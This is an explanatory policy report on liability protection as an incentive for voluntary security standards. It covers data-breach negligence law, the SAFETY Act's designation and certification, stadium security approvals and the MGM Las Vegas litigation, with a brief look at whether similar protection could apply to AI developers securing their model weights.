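# Liability protection as an incentive to join voluntary security programs

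## How the fear of lawsuits affects a company's security

Liability protection is any rule that reduces what a company may have to pay or answer for in court after harm occurs. Governments sometimes offer companies partial protection from lawsuits after an attack as an incentive to meet a security standard that the law does not require. Protection granted by an agency, such as a lighter fine or a promise not to enforce a rule, is called regulatory relief. Lawyers call either kind a safe harbor if the company earns it by meeting stated conditions. The fullest American example is the SAFETY Act of 2002, which limits what the seller of an anti-terrorism product or service can owe after an attack, once the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has approved the product or service. A government could offer similar protection to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose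 AI models, if they strongly protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it.

The value of liability protection to a company depends on how much it has to fear from lawsuits. Suppose a thief breaks into a retailer's database, copies the names, addresses and Social Security numbers of 200,000 customers, and puts them up for sale.

### What the customers must prove

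The thief may be abroad or penniless, and is often unknown, so the customers sue the retailer. Their claim falls under tort law, the mostly judge-made law on when one party must compensate another for harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes its starting point as a duty on everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. A company that fails to take such care is negligent and must pay for the resulting harm. Under strict liability, a company must pay however careful it was, but courts apply that rule mainly to unusually dangerous activities such as storing explosives. The customers therefore rely mostly on negligence. They can also bring other claims, but Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Philadelphia Casino Data Breach* (2026) describes a Pennsylvania ruling in which the judge dismissed claims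 of implied contract, breach of confidence, invasion of privacy and unjust enrichment, and allowed only the negligence claim to proceed.

A negligence claim requires a duty, a breach of that duty, causation and damages. In *Collins et al. v. Athens Orthopedic Clinic, P.A*, Justice Peterson (2019), writing for the Supreme Court of Georgia, applied these elements to a case much like the retailer's. According to the complaint, a hacker took the records of at least 200,000 patients from a clinic and demanded a ransom. The clinic refused to pay, and the hacker offered some of the data for sale.

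Duty looks like the weak point in a negligence claim over a data breach, because a criminal did the harm and people generally owe strangers no protection from criminals. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania addressed this in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), after thieves stole the data of 62,000 current and former employees of a hospital group and someone used it to file false tax returns. Two lower courts sided with the employer. They feared hundreds of thousands of lawsuits, saw no accepted standard of careful data protection, and thought that companies, as victims of the crime, already had reason enough to guard their systems. The state Supreme Court reversed. It held that, on the facts alleged, the employer had created the risk by collecting the data and storing it on an internet-connected system without adequate safeguards. A third party's crime ends a company's responsibility only if the company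 had no reason to expect it. The court also let the employees claim for purely financial loss, although business groups backing the employer had told the court that most states refuse such claims.

States still differ on whether companies have a legal duty to guard against data breaches, notes CLM, an association of insurance-claims professionals. Georgia's appeals court recognized a duty to guard against foreseeable breaches only in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Atlanta Urology Practice Data Breach Suit Gets Revived on Appeal* (2025). The law firm Proskauer explains that an English judge ruling in 2021 saw no need for a duty in negligence where a data protection statute already applied.

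Injury is also hard to prove, since a customer whose number is for sale may not have lost any money. Georgia's lower court had treated the patients' spending on credit monitoring as a precaution against speculative harm. Peterson disagreed, reasoning that a criminal had taken the data to sell it and that an "imminent and substantial" risk of identity theft was enough to let the case proceed. In federal court the same issue arises as standing, the rule that only someone with a concrete injury may sue. The Fourth Circuit appeals court allowed a suit in 2025 after driver's license numbers appeared on the dark web, though Bloomberg Law's *Elephant Insurance Faces Revived Class Suit Over License Hack* (2025) notes that the ruling deepened a disagreement among the federal appeals courts. The case settled before the US Supreme Court could take it up, and Mealey's *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition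 Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision* (2026) reports that the ruling stands.

A customer who sues must also prove that the fraud resulted from this theft, which is hard when the same Social Security number may have leaked from three other companies. Romanosky (2019) observes that liability works best when the source of an injury is known, which is often not the case in data theft.

A customer who wins her lawsuit receives compensatory damages equal to her loss. If the company's conduct was outrageous, courts can add punitive damages.

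### Why the retailer spends too little, and what a lawsuit changes

Suppose a theft would cost a retailer's customers $100 each, or $20 million in all, and cost the retailer $2 million in repairs and lost sales. Better security, at $400,000 a year, would cut the chance of a theft from 5% to 2% a year. That would prevent $660,000 of expected loss a year, so the security is worth buying. But $600,000 of that loss would fall on the customers. The retailer would save only $60,000 a year, so if it considered only its own accounts, it would not buy the security. These figures are invented, but the pattern is general.

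Liability makes a company count its customers' losses among its own costs. Its expected liability is the probability of harm times the amount it would pay, so a 5% yearly chance of paying $20 million comes to $1 million a year. A retailer that skips a $400,000 upgrade that would save its customers $600,000 is negligent in the economist's sense (Judge Learned Hand expressed this comparison as a formula in a 1947 opinion). If it buys the upgrade, it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, so it buys the upgrade. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the proof that strict liability leads to the same level of care, as long as courts get the facts right and the company can pay.

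Those conditions often fail. Suppose only one theft in four ends in payment, because customers cannot trace the fraud or never sue. The retailer's expected liability drops to $250,000. Even with its own $60,000 saving added, that is less than the cost of the upgrade, so the retailer leaves the database as it was. Its assets also limit its liability, since a retailer worth $5 million has no more to lose from a $200 million judgment than from a $20 million one. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) counted the chance of escaping suit and the inability to pay among the main considerations in choosing between liability and direct regulation. A company's reachable liability is the part of a harm that it can expect to pay for, given the law, the difficulty of proof and its own assets.

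Insurance complicates the retailer's incentive to guard its data but does not change it much. If the insurer can see how well the retailer guards the data, a careless retailer pays a higher premium and the incentive survives. If the insurer cannot see this, the retailer may take less care because the insurer will bear part of the loss, a problem known as moral hazard.

Liability can also create too strong an incentive. Courts make mistakes about what reasonable care required, and Shavell notes that companies may overspend to avoid a mistaken verdict. Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that every dollar that reaches a victim costs a dollar or more in legal and related expenses. The number of suits over data theft is rising fast. The law firm Duane Morris counted 108 class actions over data breaches in 2018 and 1,488 in 2024, according to Leader's Edge (2025), and Maatman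 and Riley's *DMCAR Trend #6* puts the 2025 figure at about 1,822. It adds that judges dismiss these suits at increasingly high rates and that many others settle before any ruling. A retailer with sound security thus has some reason to fear a suit that it would win. This is a reasonable argument for liability protection, since relief that removed only the mistaken and wasteful part of the fear would do customers little harm.

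### The kinds of relief, from weakest to strongest

Liability relief changes who bears the $20 million loss, or how hard customers must work to shift it to the company, but doesn't reduce the loss itself. DHS's *Cybersecurity Incentives Study* (2013) lists possible incentives for companies to adopt a voluntary security standard. The legal incentives range from protection for internal security reviews to full indemnity, under which someone else, in practice the taxpayer, pays the company's bill.

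Confidentiality is the mildest protection. The retailer reports its weaknesses to the government, or records them in a self-assessment, and the customers' lawyers are not allowed to use the document. The customers lose evidence, possibly the best they would have had, but without confidentiality the document might not exist. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that fear of liability can discourage companies from investigating and recording their own risks.

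Another form of protection is a lighter penalty. For example, a regulator fines a retailer $300,000 instead of $1 million because the retailer met the program's security standard. The government collects $700,000 less and the fine deters less, but the reduction doesn't affect customers' own claims.

Under a ban on punitive damages, customers can still recover their $100 each but nothing more. But the retailer pays for only one theft in four. *Punitive Damages*, by Polinsky and Shavell, argues that courts should ordinarily award such damages only when an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability, to make up for that chance. Total damages of four times the harm would restore the retailer's expected liability to the full $1 million. The ban prevents that correction, which hurts future customers because a more worried retailer would have guarded their data better. The size of this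 effect depends on how often courts would have awarded punitive damages, since they consider the company's misconduct and do not apply the economists' formula.

An affirmative defense lets the retailer defeat the claim entirely by proving that it met the standard. Ordinarily, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, compliance with a regulation is only evidence of reasonable care, so a jury may still find that a careful retailer would have done more. Under the defense, customers can no longer make that argument, so they lose if the thief got in through a gap that the standard did not cover.

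A rebuttable presumption also shifts the burden of proof to the customers. The court assumes that the retailer qualifies for protection until the customers prove otherwise, and the evidence they need is mostly in the retailer's files, so people with good claims but little evidence lose. The ranking of these protections is not strict, because a presumption that is easy to rebut can be worth less to a company than a complete defense that is easy to prove.

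A liability cap sets a maximum on the damages a company must pay. If a theft causes 200,000 customers $20 million in harm and the cap is $5 million, they receive $25 each and bear the remaining $15 million themselves. The cap doesn't reduce compensation for small thefts, so it matters almost only in disasters. Once damages reach the cap, a worse disaster doesn't increase what the company pays in damages.

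Full immunity leaves the customers with the entire loss, however careless the retailer was. Van der Merwe and colleagues cite Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for content they host, as an example of a broad liability shield without conditions. They think a similar shield for frontier AI companies would be unwise. They consider shields that depend on meeting a standard more defensible, though these too weaken the incentive to exceed it.

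### Removing a fear and paying a reward

Arguments for all these kinds of relief often confuse two different aims. A small firm, for example, might build a tool that detects intruders in databases, which a retailer would buy for $50,000 a year. If the tool misses a thief, the retailer's customers may sue the maker as well, for a share of $20 million. law.co.il's *U.S. Federal Court Decision Highlights Duty of Care in Software Security* (2024) describes a California ruling that Accellion, whose file-transfer software hackers had breached, could owe a duty of care to people who had never used the software but whose data passed through it. Since the maker earns a small fee for a product that mostly benefits others, a sensible board might decide not to sell it. Relief can then improve security, even though it weakens the maker's own incentive to take care, because without it the tool would not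 be sold. The SAFETY Act protects sellers for this reason.

The retailer's case is different because it already holds the database, and no useful product depends on liability relief. The relief rewards the retailer for securing itself, and its customers give up legal claims to provide that reward. Customers benefit only if the standard produces more security than the fear of their lawsuits did.

The federal government considered offering liability protection in 2013, after President Obama ordered the writing of a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework for critical infrastructure and asked three departments how to get companies to adopt it. DHS reasoned that a company would consider only the measures it did not already have, and would compare their extra cost with their extra benefit, including the losses it expected to avoid. The department lacked the data to estimate either. The Department of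 Commerce's *Discussion of Recommendations to the President on Incentives* recommended studying the tort risks that companies actually faced, and whether those risks "promote or inhibit participation", before anyone settled on limits to liability. The question was a good one because a company afraid of being found negligent has a motive to adopt a recognized standard, since compliance helps its defense, and a general limit on liability would weaken that motive. The National Law Review reported that the White House included reduced tort liability among the incentives it proposed for study that year. In February 2015 the White House dropped the idea of incentives and left adoption to the market, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Farewell, Federal Cybersecurity Incentives?* (2015).

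The value of liability protection is also limited, because a government cannot relieve a company of more liability than it faces. The retailer that expects to pay for one theft in four has an expected liability of $250,000 a year, but the upgrade costs $400,000. Even full immunity would not persuade it to upgrade unless the savings from not having to fight lawsuits, or some benefit outside the courts, made up the difference.

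## How the SAFETY Act limits liability

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in November 2002 so that the threat of lawsuits would not keep useful anti-terrorism products off the market. A company that screens bags at an arena has far more to fear from a lawsuit than a retailer that stores customer data, because one missed bomb could bring claims worth many times what the company owns. When the act passed, insurers were still working out how to price that risk after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

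The statute has only four sections (6 U.S.C. 441–444), and the U.S. Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023) shows no amendment since 2002. Most of the working detail is in a regulation, 6 C.F.R. Part 25. The Department of Homeland Security's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006) contains the regulation's final text and explains the department's reasoning at length. Part 25 was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026.

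In that explanation, DHS argued that fear of liability was holding back too many products. It acknowledged that a law that brings more products to market might lower their average quality, because companies without protection develop only the products with the strongest demand, which may be the most effective ones. DHS tentatively concluded that the public would still gain, but it gave no dollar estimate.

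### What DHS can approve

Any person or firm that sells or otherwise provides an anti-terrorism technology may apply. The law calls a successful applicant the seller, whether its customers are government agencies or private businesses. Under the U.S. Code, a technology is any product, service or software whose specific purpose is to stop, detect or discourage terrorist attacks or to reduce the harm they do, including an existing product that someone adapted or bought for that purpose. The regulation adds examples such as consulting, software development, threat assessments and vulnerability studies. A leaflet from the Department of Homeland Security also lists layered security programs, which combine several measures. An arena owner can therefore seek approval for its own program of guards, cameras and barriers, as can the firms that supply it.

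A service is harder to evaluate than a machine. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *FAQs*, a service provider generally has to show that it follows a well-documented, repeatable process that works consistently. Approval can cover the whole process, including any equipment the provider installs. DHS has also left open the possibility of approving a technical standard itself as a technology.

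Congress gave DHS seven criteria for deciding which technologies qualify. Three concern whether the technology works: whether the federal government has used it before or it has been shown to be effective, the results of any feasible scientific studies, and its value in preventing, defeating or responding to attacks. DHS also considers whether the technology is ready for immediate deployment and how much danger the public would face without it. The last two criteria are whether the seller's potential liability to third parties is extraordinarily large or impossible to quantify, and whether the technology would probably go unused without the Act's protection.

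The regulation adds the opinions of federal, state and local officials and any other factor that DHS finds relevant. DHS decides how much weight to give each criterion and may approve a technology that fails one or more of them. This discretion matters most for the two criteria about need, which would otherwise limit the Act to products that companies keep off the market for fear of lawsuits. Because DHS can set those two criteria aside, the Act can also reward a company with liability protection for a product it would have sold anyway.

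### How DHS reviews an application

DHS judges applications mostly on documents the seller submits, and its *FAQs* tell applicants not to send samples. For a detector, the *FAQs* ask for figures such as the probability of detection, the limits of detection and the false alarm rate in a realistic environment, so a company that makes an outdoor sensor should have tested it outdoors. A service provider can submit results from past deployments. The reviewers come from federal agencies, national laboratories, federally funded research centers and universities, according to the department's list of its experts. They may request more data, consult other agencies or run their own studies, but the regulation does not require them to. DHS has adopted no technical standards for judging applications, so applicants have no published threshold to meet.

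The Department of Homeland Security's *SAFETY Act Application Kit*, in an edition valid until 2013, estimated that the paperwork takes 50 hours on average. DHS takes up to 30 days to check that an application is complete and up to 90 more to decide, and it can add 45 days without giving a reason. It holds no formal hearing. A rejected applicant has no right to appeal but can apply again.

A seller can take a shortcut to approval by showing that its technology is substantially equivalent to one already approved. DHS can also issue a block designation for a category of technology that relies on established performance standards. Any qualified seller in that category can then apply without proving the technical merits again. The block designation comes closer than the Act's other procedures to a standing offer of protection to any company that meets a known standard.

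### The three levels of approval

The lowest level, a developmental testing and evaluation designation, is for a promising technology that still needs field trials. It normally lasts no more than three years, DHS can end it at any time, and it covers only attacks that happen while it is in force.

A full designation requires evidence from operational tests or past use that the technology works. Certification requires a further review, in which DHS must find that the technology is safe to use, does what it is meant to do and matches the specifications the seller gave. The seller must provide safety and hazard analyses for this review. Only a technology with a designation can receive certification, although a company can apply for both at once.

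Designation and certification last for five to eight years, usually five, and the seller can apply for renewal during the last two years. Some companies asked DHS for permanent approvals, or for approvals lasting at least ten years. DHS refused because threats and insurance markets change. But the expiry date affects only new sales. A scanner that an arena buys in the fourth year of a designation keeps its protection for as long as the arena uses it, even if attackers have since learned to defeat it. DHS can also extend protection to scanners that customers bought before the approval, but only for attacks that happen after the approval.

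A seller must notify DHS if it changes a technology so much that the approval no longer describes it. If DHS does not respond to the notice within 60 days, the change counts as approved. An earlier version of the rule would have ended the protection automatically if a seller made a significant change that DHS had not approved. The American Bar Association's public contract lawyers objected that a plaintiff could then void an approval after an attack by pointing to some past alteration. In response, DHS revised the rule so that no change ends an approval automatically or retroactively.

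### What designation gives the seller

The main benefit of designation is a liability cap. DHS sets how much liability insurance the seller must carry, and the seller cannot owe more than that amount for all claims arising from an attack, including other companies' claims for reimbursement.

To set the required amount of insurance, DHS may consider what the seller and comparable companies carry, past losses from mass-casualty events, and the effect of insurance costs on the product's price. Congress barred DHS from requiring more insurance than private insurers reasonably offer on the world market, or so much that its cost would unreasonably distort the technology's price. The cap therefore depends more on what insurance the seller can buy than on how much harm an attack could do. The cap still applies if the seller lets its insurance lapse. DHS may then terminate the designation, but the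 seller owes no more than the required amount for scanners already sold, and there may be no insurer to pay the victims.

The Act bars punitive damages and interest for the period before judgment. It also limits joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole award from any one of several wrongdoers, usually the one with money. The Act ends this for noneconomic losses such as pain, grief and disfigurement, but not for economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages. If a jury finds a seller 20% responsible, the seller pays 20% of the noneconomic losses, and only to victims who suffered physical harm. The regulation excludes fear and mental anguish from physical harm, so a spectator who escapes unhurt but can no longer bear crowds recovers nothing for that. Haynes Boone's *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act*, a law firm's summary, overstates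 the protection by describing defendants as free of joint liability in general.

Compensation from other sources reduces what the seller owes. If a health insurer pays $80,000 of a victim's hospital bills, her award against the seller falls by $80,000. Benefits that she is entitled to but has not yet received also reduce the award.

All these claims must go to federal court, under a cause of action the Act created. The judge still applies the law of the state where the attack occurred, unless it conflicts with federal law, so victims must prove much the same things as in an ordinary state case.

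The government does not cover victims' losses above the cap. Agencies can promise some contractors full indemnity under an older law, Public Law 85-804. Since 2003, an executive order has required most agencies to ask DHS whether SAFETY Act protection would be appropriate before they grant such indemnity for an anti-terrorism technology. Where the Act replaces indemnity, the cost of a disaster shifts from taxpayers to the victims and their own insurers.

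### Why victims can sue only the seller

DHS concluded that victims may sue only the seller over the performance of an approved technology. One reason it gave was that if victims could sue an arena for relying on a faulty scanner, the arena would demand reimbursement from the scanner's seller, which would indirectly bring back the lawsuits that Congress meant to limit. Under the regulation, victims cannot sue the technology's buyers, the buyers' contractors, its downstream users or the seller's suppliers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Litigation management* had the same wording in January 2025.

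The SAFETY Act gives customers a reason to prefer approved products, so it increases demand for approved technology as well as supply. An arena owner that installs an unapproved scanner may be sued when the scanner fails. On DHS's reading, an owner that installs an approved one is not liable for the failure and does not have to apply for this protection. Federal purchasing officials must also consider the Act's benefits when they plan acquisitions. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *50.203 General* describes the protections as extending to others in the supply and distribution chain.

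The customer's protection has limits. If the attackers came in through a loading dock that the arena had left unguarded, victims could argue that their claim had nothing to do with the scanner and could not cause its seller a loss. The Act also does not shield anyone who commits an attack or knowingly helps with it. The seller must try to obtain mutual waivers from its customers and suppliers, under which each company bears its own losses. An arena that signs one cannot recover its repair costs or lost ticket sales from the scanner company. Several businesses told DHS that such waivers were unusual and that their partners might refuse, and DHS agreed to require only a good-faith effort to obtain them.

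It is uncertain whether the courts would accept the seller-only rule. DHS relies mainly on a clause that allows the federal claim only for injuries that sellers cause. But the U.S. Code also requires the seller's insurance to protect its customers and suppliers "to the extent of their potential liability". Congress would have had little reason to write that if it thought customers and suppliers had no liability. When companies pointed out the mismatch, DHS said it would not require sellers' policies to cover those other businesses. The department's *FAQs* attribute the seller-only rule to DHS's interpretation of the Act. Litigation over the 2017 Las Vegas shooting raised the issue but did not settle it. If a court rejected DHS's interpretation, the arena could be sued, while the seller's liability would still be capped.

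### The government contractor defense

Certification adds a defense that the courts developed for military suppliers. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine copilot, drowned when his helicopter crashed off the Virginia coast. His estate sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, over the design of the escape hatch and won before a jury. An appeals court ordered judgment for Sikorsky, and the case went to the Supreme Court.

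By five votes to four, the justices held that federal law can displace a state's liability rules in such a case. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that the duty of care under state law was directly contrary to the company's duty under its government contract. Federal law already protects the government itself from suits over its discretionary decisions, and a judgment against the contractor could threaten the same decisions. A supplier of military equipment therefore escapes liability for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

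- The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to those specifications.
- The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The *Boyle* defense makes sense because the government took part in choosing the design. A seller certified under the SAFETY Act may have designed its scanner alone and sold it to a private arena. Congress kept the defense for such a seller but replaced the conditions. DHS reviews the design, and its certificate creates a rebuttable presumption that the defense applies. According to a post on the legal blog Inside Government Contracts, which summarized guidance DHS issued in 2015, a seller has to show only a valid certification and the absence of unapproved material changes to be entitled to a "presumption of dismissal". Raymond Biagini, one of the two lawyers named on the post,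 wrote key provisions of the Act. DHS also maintains that Congress adopted the defense as it stood in 2002, so later decisions that narrowed *Boyle* would not weaken a certificate.

Victims can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller acted fraudulently or with willful misconduct when it submitted information to DHS. The regulation makes this harder than the statute does by requiring clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil plaintiffs usually face, and proof of a "knowing and deliberate intent to deceive the Department". A seller that tested its scanner carelessly but reported the results honestly keeps the defense. So does a seller whose estimate of future casualties turns out badly wrong, because DHS requires only that such estimates be made in good faith. Any proof of deceit would probably be in the application file, and DHS keeps the whole file confidential,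 including the fact that the company applied. Victims would probably need a court order to see it.

Even proof of fraud might not restore full liability. The fraud exception is in the provision on the government contractor defense. The liability cap is in a separate section, which has no such exception and applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law". On the plain text, a seller that deceived DHS would lose the defense but still owe no more than the cap, though a judge might try hard to avoid that result.

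### Why certification is not complete immunity

Certification provides less than full immunity, even apart from the exception for fraud. Lawyers who promote the Act often overstate the protection by describing it as immunity. Haynes Boone, for example, calls certification a complete defense against product liability claims.

Congress did not list the claims that the government contractor defense defeats under the Act. DHS considers it clear that a certified seller is not liable for design defects or failure to warn, but a procurement notice in the Federal Register (2007) mentions only design defects. It is less clear whether the defense covers manufacturing defects. A scanner that left the factory with a dead sensor would not match the design that DHS reviewed, so victims could argue that the certificate does not cover it. Courts faced this problem before the Act existed. In *Bailey v. McDonnell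 Douglas Corp* (1993), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit considered how *Boyle* affected a suit over an aircraft in which the plaintiff alleged both manufacturing and design defects. Services raise a similar difficulty, since a guard who falls asleep is not following the procedure that DHS approved. DHS could reply that Congress applied the presumption to any "product liability or other lawsuit", which is broad enough to include a suit over the guard's conduct. As of 2015, no court had tested the Act's protections, according to Inside Government Contracts.

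A certificate does not cover products that the company sells after the certificate expires. The seller must still obey every other law that applies to its product, so a company whose technology uses a pesticide must follow the federal pesticide rules. Neither designation nor certification limits liability for harm that occurs without an act of terrorism, such as a spectator's injury from a faulty scanner.

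### Who decides that an attack was terrorism

Under the statutory definition, the act must be unlawful and must harm a person, property or an entity in the United States (or anywhere, in the case of American airlines and certain American vessels). The attacker must also use, or try to use, a weapon or other means "designed or intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss" to Americans or American institutions.

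The SAFETY Act's definition of an act of terrorism does not mention a political motive or a foreign connection, so a mass shooting by an American with a private grievance could qualify. DHS counts financial harm and looks at where the damage occurs rather than where the attacker was. It noted that this was especially important for cyberterrorism, because the location of such an attack may be hard to establish. A destructive attack from abroad on a bank's computers could therefore meet the definition, though it is less clear that the theft of an AI model would.

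Even when an attack fits the definition, the Act applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that it was an act of terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security's *Benefits To Your Company* confirms that the protections apply only to events the Secretary has designated. The regulation lets an under secretary handle everything else in the program but reserves this decision for the Secretary. Neither the statute nor the regulation sets a deadline for the decision or gives sellers and victims a procedure for requesting it. A company can therefore pay for its insurance, hold a valid certificate for years, and learn only after an attack whether it has any protection. That uncertainty makes the Act less valuable to a cautious board, particularly for attacks that a Secretary might have political reasons not to call terrorism.

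### An attack on an arena

In a hypothetical case, attackers carry explosives past the screening at an arena and cause $900 million in losses to spectators and neighbors. Of this, $600 million is economic loss and $300 million is pain and other noneconomic loss among people with physical injuries. A jury finds that the private company running the screening was careless and assigns it 20% of the responsibility and the attackers the other 80%. The company's assets and insurance total $200 million.

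Suppose first that the company has no approval from DHS, and that state law lets victims collect the full award from any wrongdoer. The company owes $900 million, plus any punitive damages. It pays $200 million and goes bankrupt. The victims can also sue the manufacturer of its detectors, and the arena for hiring the company.

Now suppose that the company has a designation that requires $50 million of insurance, and that the Secretary declares the attack an act of terrorism. The company's share of the noneconomic loss is 20% of $300 million, or $60 million. Health insurers and government programs cover $250 million of the economic loss, which leaves $350 million. The company would owe $410 million, but the cap reduces this to $50 million, less than six cents for each dollar of loss. The victims bear the other $360 million. Neither the statute nor the regulation specifies how they should divide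 the $50 million.

The other limits on damages make no difference in an attack of this size, because the cap would have reduced a $900 million award to the same $50 million. They affect payments only in smaller attacks, where the award might fall below the cap. The designation also saves the company from bankruptcy, because its insurer can pay the whole $50 million. The company still pays its deductible, loses some customers and perhaps its reputation, and faces higher premiums.

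With certification, the company asks the court to dismiss the suit, and the victims collect nothing from the company unless they prove fraud or persuade the judge that the defense doesn't cover their claim. Even then, the cap would limit them to $50 million. Compared with designation, certification mostly saves the insurer money, so the company itself gains a shorter lawsuit and, if the insurer passes on the savings, a cheaper policy.

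| Approval | Most that the screening company owes | Most that victims collect from it | Can victims sue the arena over the screening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $900 million, plus any punitive damages | $200 million | Yes |
| Designation | $50 million | $50 million | No, on DHS's reading |
| Certification | Nothing, or $50 million if the defense fails | Nothing, or $50 million if the defense fails | No, on DHS's reading |

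These protections depend on the Secretary's declaration. Without it, a company with a certificate owes $900 million and can pay $200 million, the same as a company with no approval.

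## What the SAFETY Act has achieved since 2002

The SAFETY Act had a slow start. DHS had expected 1,000 applications, but by May 2004, eighteen months after the law passed, it had received 19 full applications and 83 preliminary ones and had approved none. The chairmen of three congressional committees complained to the Secretary about red tape, according to Crowell & Moring's *Safety Act Red Tape Wins The First Round* (2004). By July 2005, DHS had 106 completed applications and 218 preliminary ones, according to Route Fifty's *Caught in the act* (2005).

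DHS then made applying easier. In Nextgov's *Lawmakers debate anti-terrorism technology progress* (2006), Jay Cohen, the under secretary responsible, said the new final rule had cut the review from 150 days to a maximum of 120. In its 2006 application kit, DHS estimated that the paperwork for an application took 120 hours, more than twice its later estimate. DHS charges no fee for the review.

The number of approvals passed 1,000 by about 2018, when HSToday marked the program's fifteenth year. Jones, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *Luncheon With Special Guests From DHS*, report more than 1,400 approved applications since 2004. Jennifer Jones is deputy director of the DHS office that runs the program. These totals suggest about 60 approvals a year since 2018, though both are rounded and the later one may include renewals. The DHS *SAFETY Act Metrics* page gives no yearly series. It covers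 applications and average review times for the previous 12 months, and also counts reviews that have lasted more than 165 days, the longest the regulation allows.

The schedule is tight for a serious technical review. Once DHS has checked that an application is complete, it has 50 days for expert review, 15 to combine the results and 25 to reach a decision, according to Jones and colleagues. Time spent waiting for an applicant to answer DHS's questions counts toward these limits.

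The program was still active in late 2026. DHS's *Designations* page shows ten approvals from July to November of that year. They include an X-ray system for vehicles, security fencing, an emergency messaging service, a crowd management company and an air cargo screening facility. Three of the ten cover the entire security programs of a football stadium in Tampa, a baseball park in Chicago and an office tower in Manhattan.

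### From scanners to stadiums

Congress wrote the Act with inventors and manufacturers in mind, but the range of approved technologies soon widened. The first approval went to Michael Stapleton Associates, a small company that trained bomb-sniffing dogs. Biagini, the lawyer who helped write the Act, described that award and many later ones at a July 2015 hearing (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Promoting and Incentivizing Cybersecurity Best Practices*, 2016). By then DHS had approved the security arrangements of the New York Stock Exchange, the Cincinnati/Northern Kentucky airport and three large sports venues. It had also approved the National Football League's stadium security standards and the league's program for auditing compliance with them.

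The NFL's standards made it easier for a stadium to describe its security as a "technology". In December 2014 DHS certified the security program of the University of Phoenix Stadium in Arizona, which followed the league's best practices. By July 2018 Yankee Stadium, Madison Square Garden and Gillette Stadium also had approvals, according to The Nevada Independent's *Liability and an obscure law*. In May 2026 DHS approved the program at Mercedes-Benz Stadium in Atlanta, a soccer World Cup venue, two weeks before the tournament began.

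Lambeau Field, home of the Green Bay Packers, is a typical case. DHS's *Approved Technologies* list describes the approved technology as the team's implementation of the NFL's best practices. It consists of physical and electronic equipment, emergency planning and trained staff, and covers the whole property, including the seating, gates, loading dock, locker rooms, command center, parking areas and utility rooms. The approval runs from July 2023 to August 2028.

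To win approval, an operator like the Packers has to document how all these parts work together. Jones and colleagues list what DHS expects to find in the security program of a major site:

- assessments of threats, vulnerabilities and risks
- written plans, policies and procedures, including plans for evacuation
- hiring, vetting and training of staff
- technical and electronic security measures
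- coordination with federal, state and local authorities
- measures of performance and effectiveness

Performance measures are probably the hardest part for a stadium. A scanner company can report how often its machine finds a hidden explosive, but a stadium that has never been attacked has no comparable figure for its program as a whole. It can offer evidence about individual elements of the program, such as results from drills, audits and tests of its guards.

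DHS keeps application files confidential, so the changes the Packers made to get their approval are not public. More generally, Biagini told the hearing that he often sends companies away because they have not done enough testing, have not analyzed hazards or risks, or have no operating and training manuals. Many return two or three months later with the work done.

These site programs are the closest precedent for approving an AI developer's whole security program, because DHS reviews the guards, equipment, hiring and procedures together. But most cover a single place. DHS approved the Atlanta program "solely at the Stadium", while an AI developer may keep copies of its model weights in several data centers, some owned by other companies. A chemical company's approval, which Biagini also described, is a better match because it covered security at all the company's facilities that came under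 a federal maritime security law. It also included cybersecurity.

The stadium approvals also relied on the leagues' best practices, because DHS's reviewers have no technical standard of their own to compare a program with. Publicity can hide this. When Allegiant Stadium won its designation, the Las Vegas Raiders announced that the stadium's security met "rigorous federal standards". Without a similar outside standard, a reviewer of an AI developer's program would have to judge the program largely on the developer's own account.

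### The Las Vegas shooting

The Act's one major legal test began on October 1, 2017, when a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel fired into the crowd at the Route 91 Harvest Festival. He killed 58 people, by the count at the time, and wounded hundreds. MGM Resorts owned both the hotel and the concert venue, and victims began suing it ten days later.

MGM had no SAFETY Act approval of its own, but Contemporary Services Corporation (CSC), the company that guarded the festival, had both a designation and a certification. CSC advertised its approval prominently on its website, according to the Los Angeles Times' *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors* (2018). On July 13, 2018, MGM sued the victims but asked for no money. Pashkoff (2018), in *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism*, explains that MGM wanted a declaratory judgment, a ruling on the parties' rights, that would release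 it from liability. The suits, filed in eight states, named more than 800 people in California and more than 200 in Nevada, according to MPR News' *MGM files lawsuits denying liability over Las Vegas shooting* (2018).

MGM's case depended on DHS's view that victims may sue only the seller of an approved technology. MGM argued that it was a "downstream user" of CSC's certified service, so the victims could sue only CSC, if anyone. MGM also needed the shooting to count as an act of terrorism, which the Secretary of Homeland Security had not declared it to be. MGM replied that the Secretary could reach no other conclusion on the facts, and that the law did not give the Secretary exclusive power to decide, so a judge could decide instead.

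DHS disagreed, stating that the Secretary held the authority, had made no determination about the shooting and was still reviewing the matter. Dismas Locaria, a lawyer who represents guard companies and stadium operators, told The Nevada Independent that asking a judge to decide "probably runs afoul of the statute and regulations". The FBI had not called the shooting terrorism either, because the gunman had no clear motive (Fortune, 2018), but the Act does not require a political motive.

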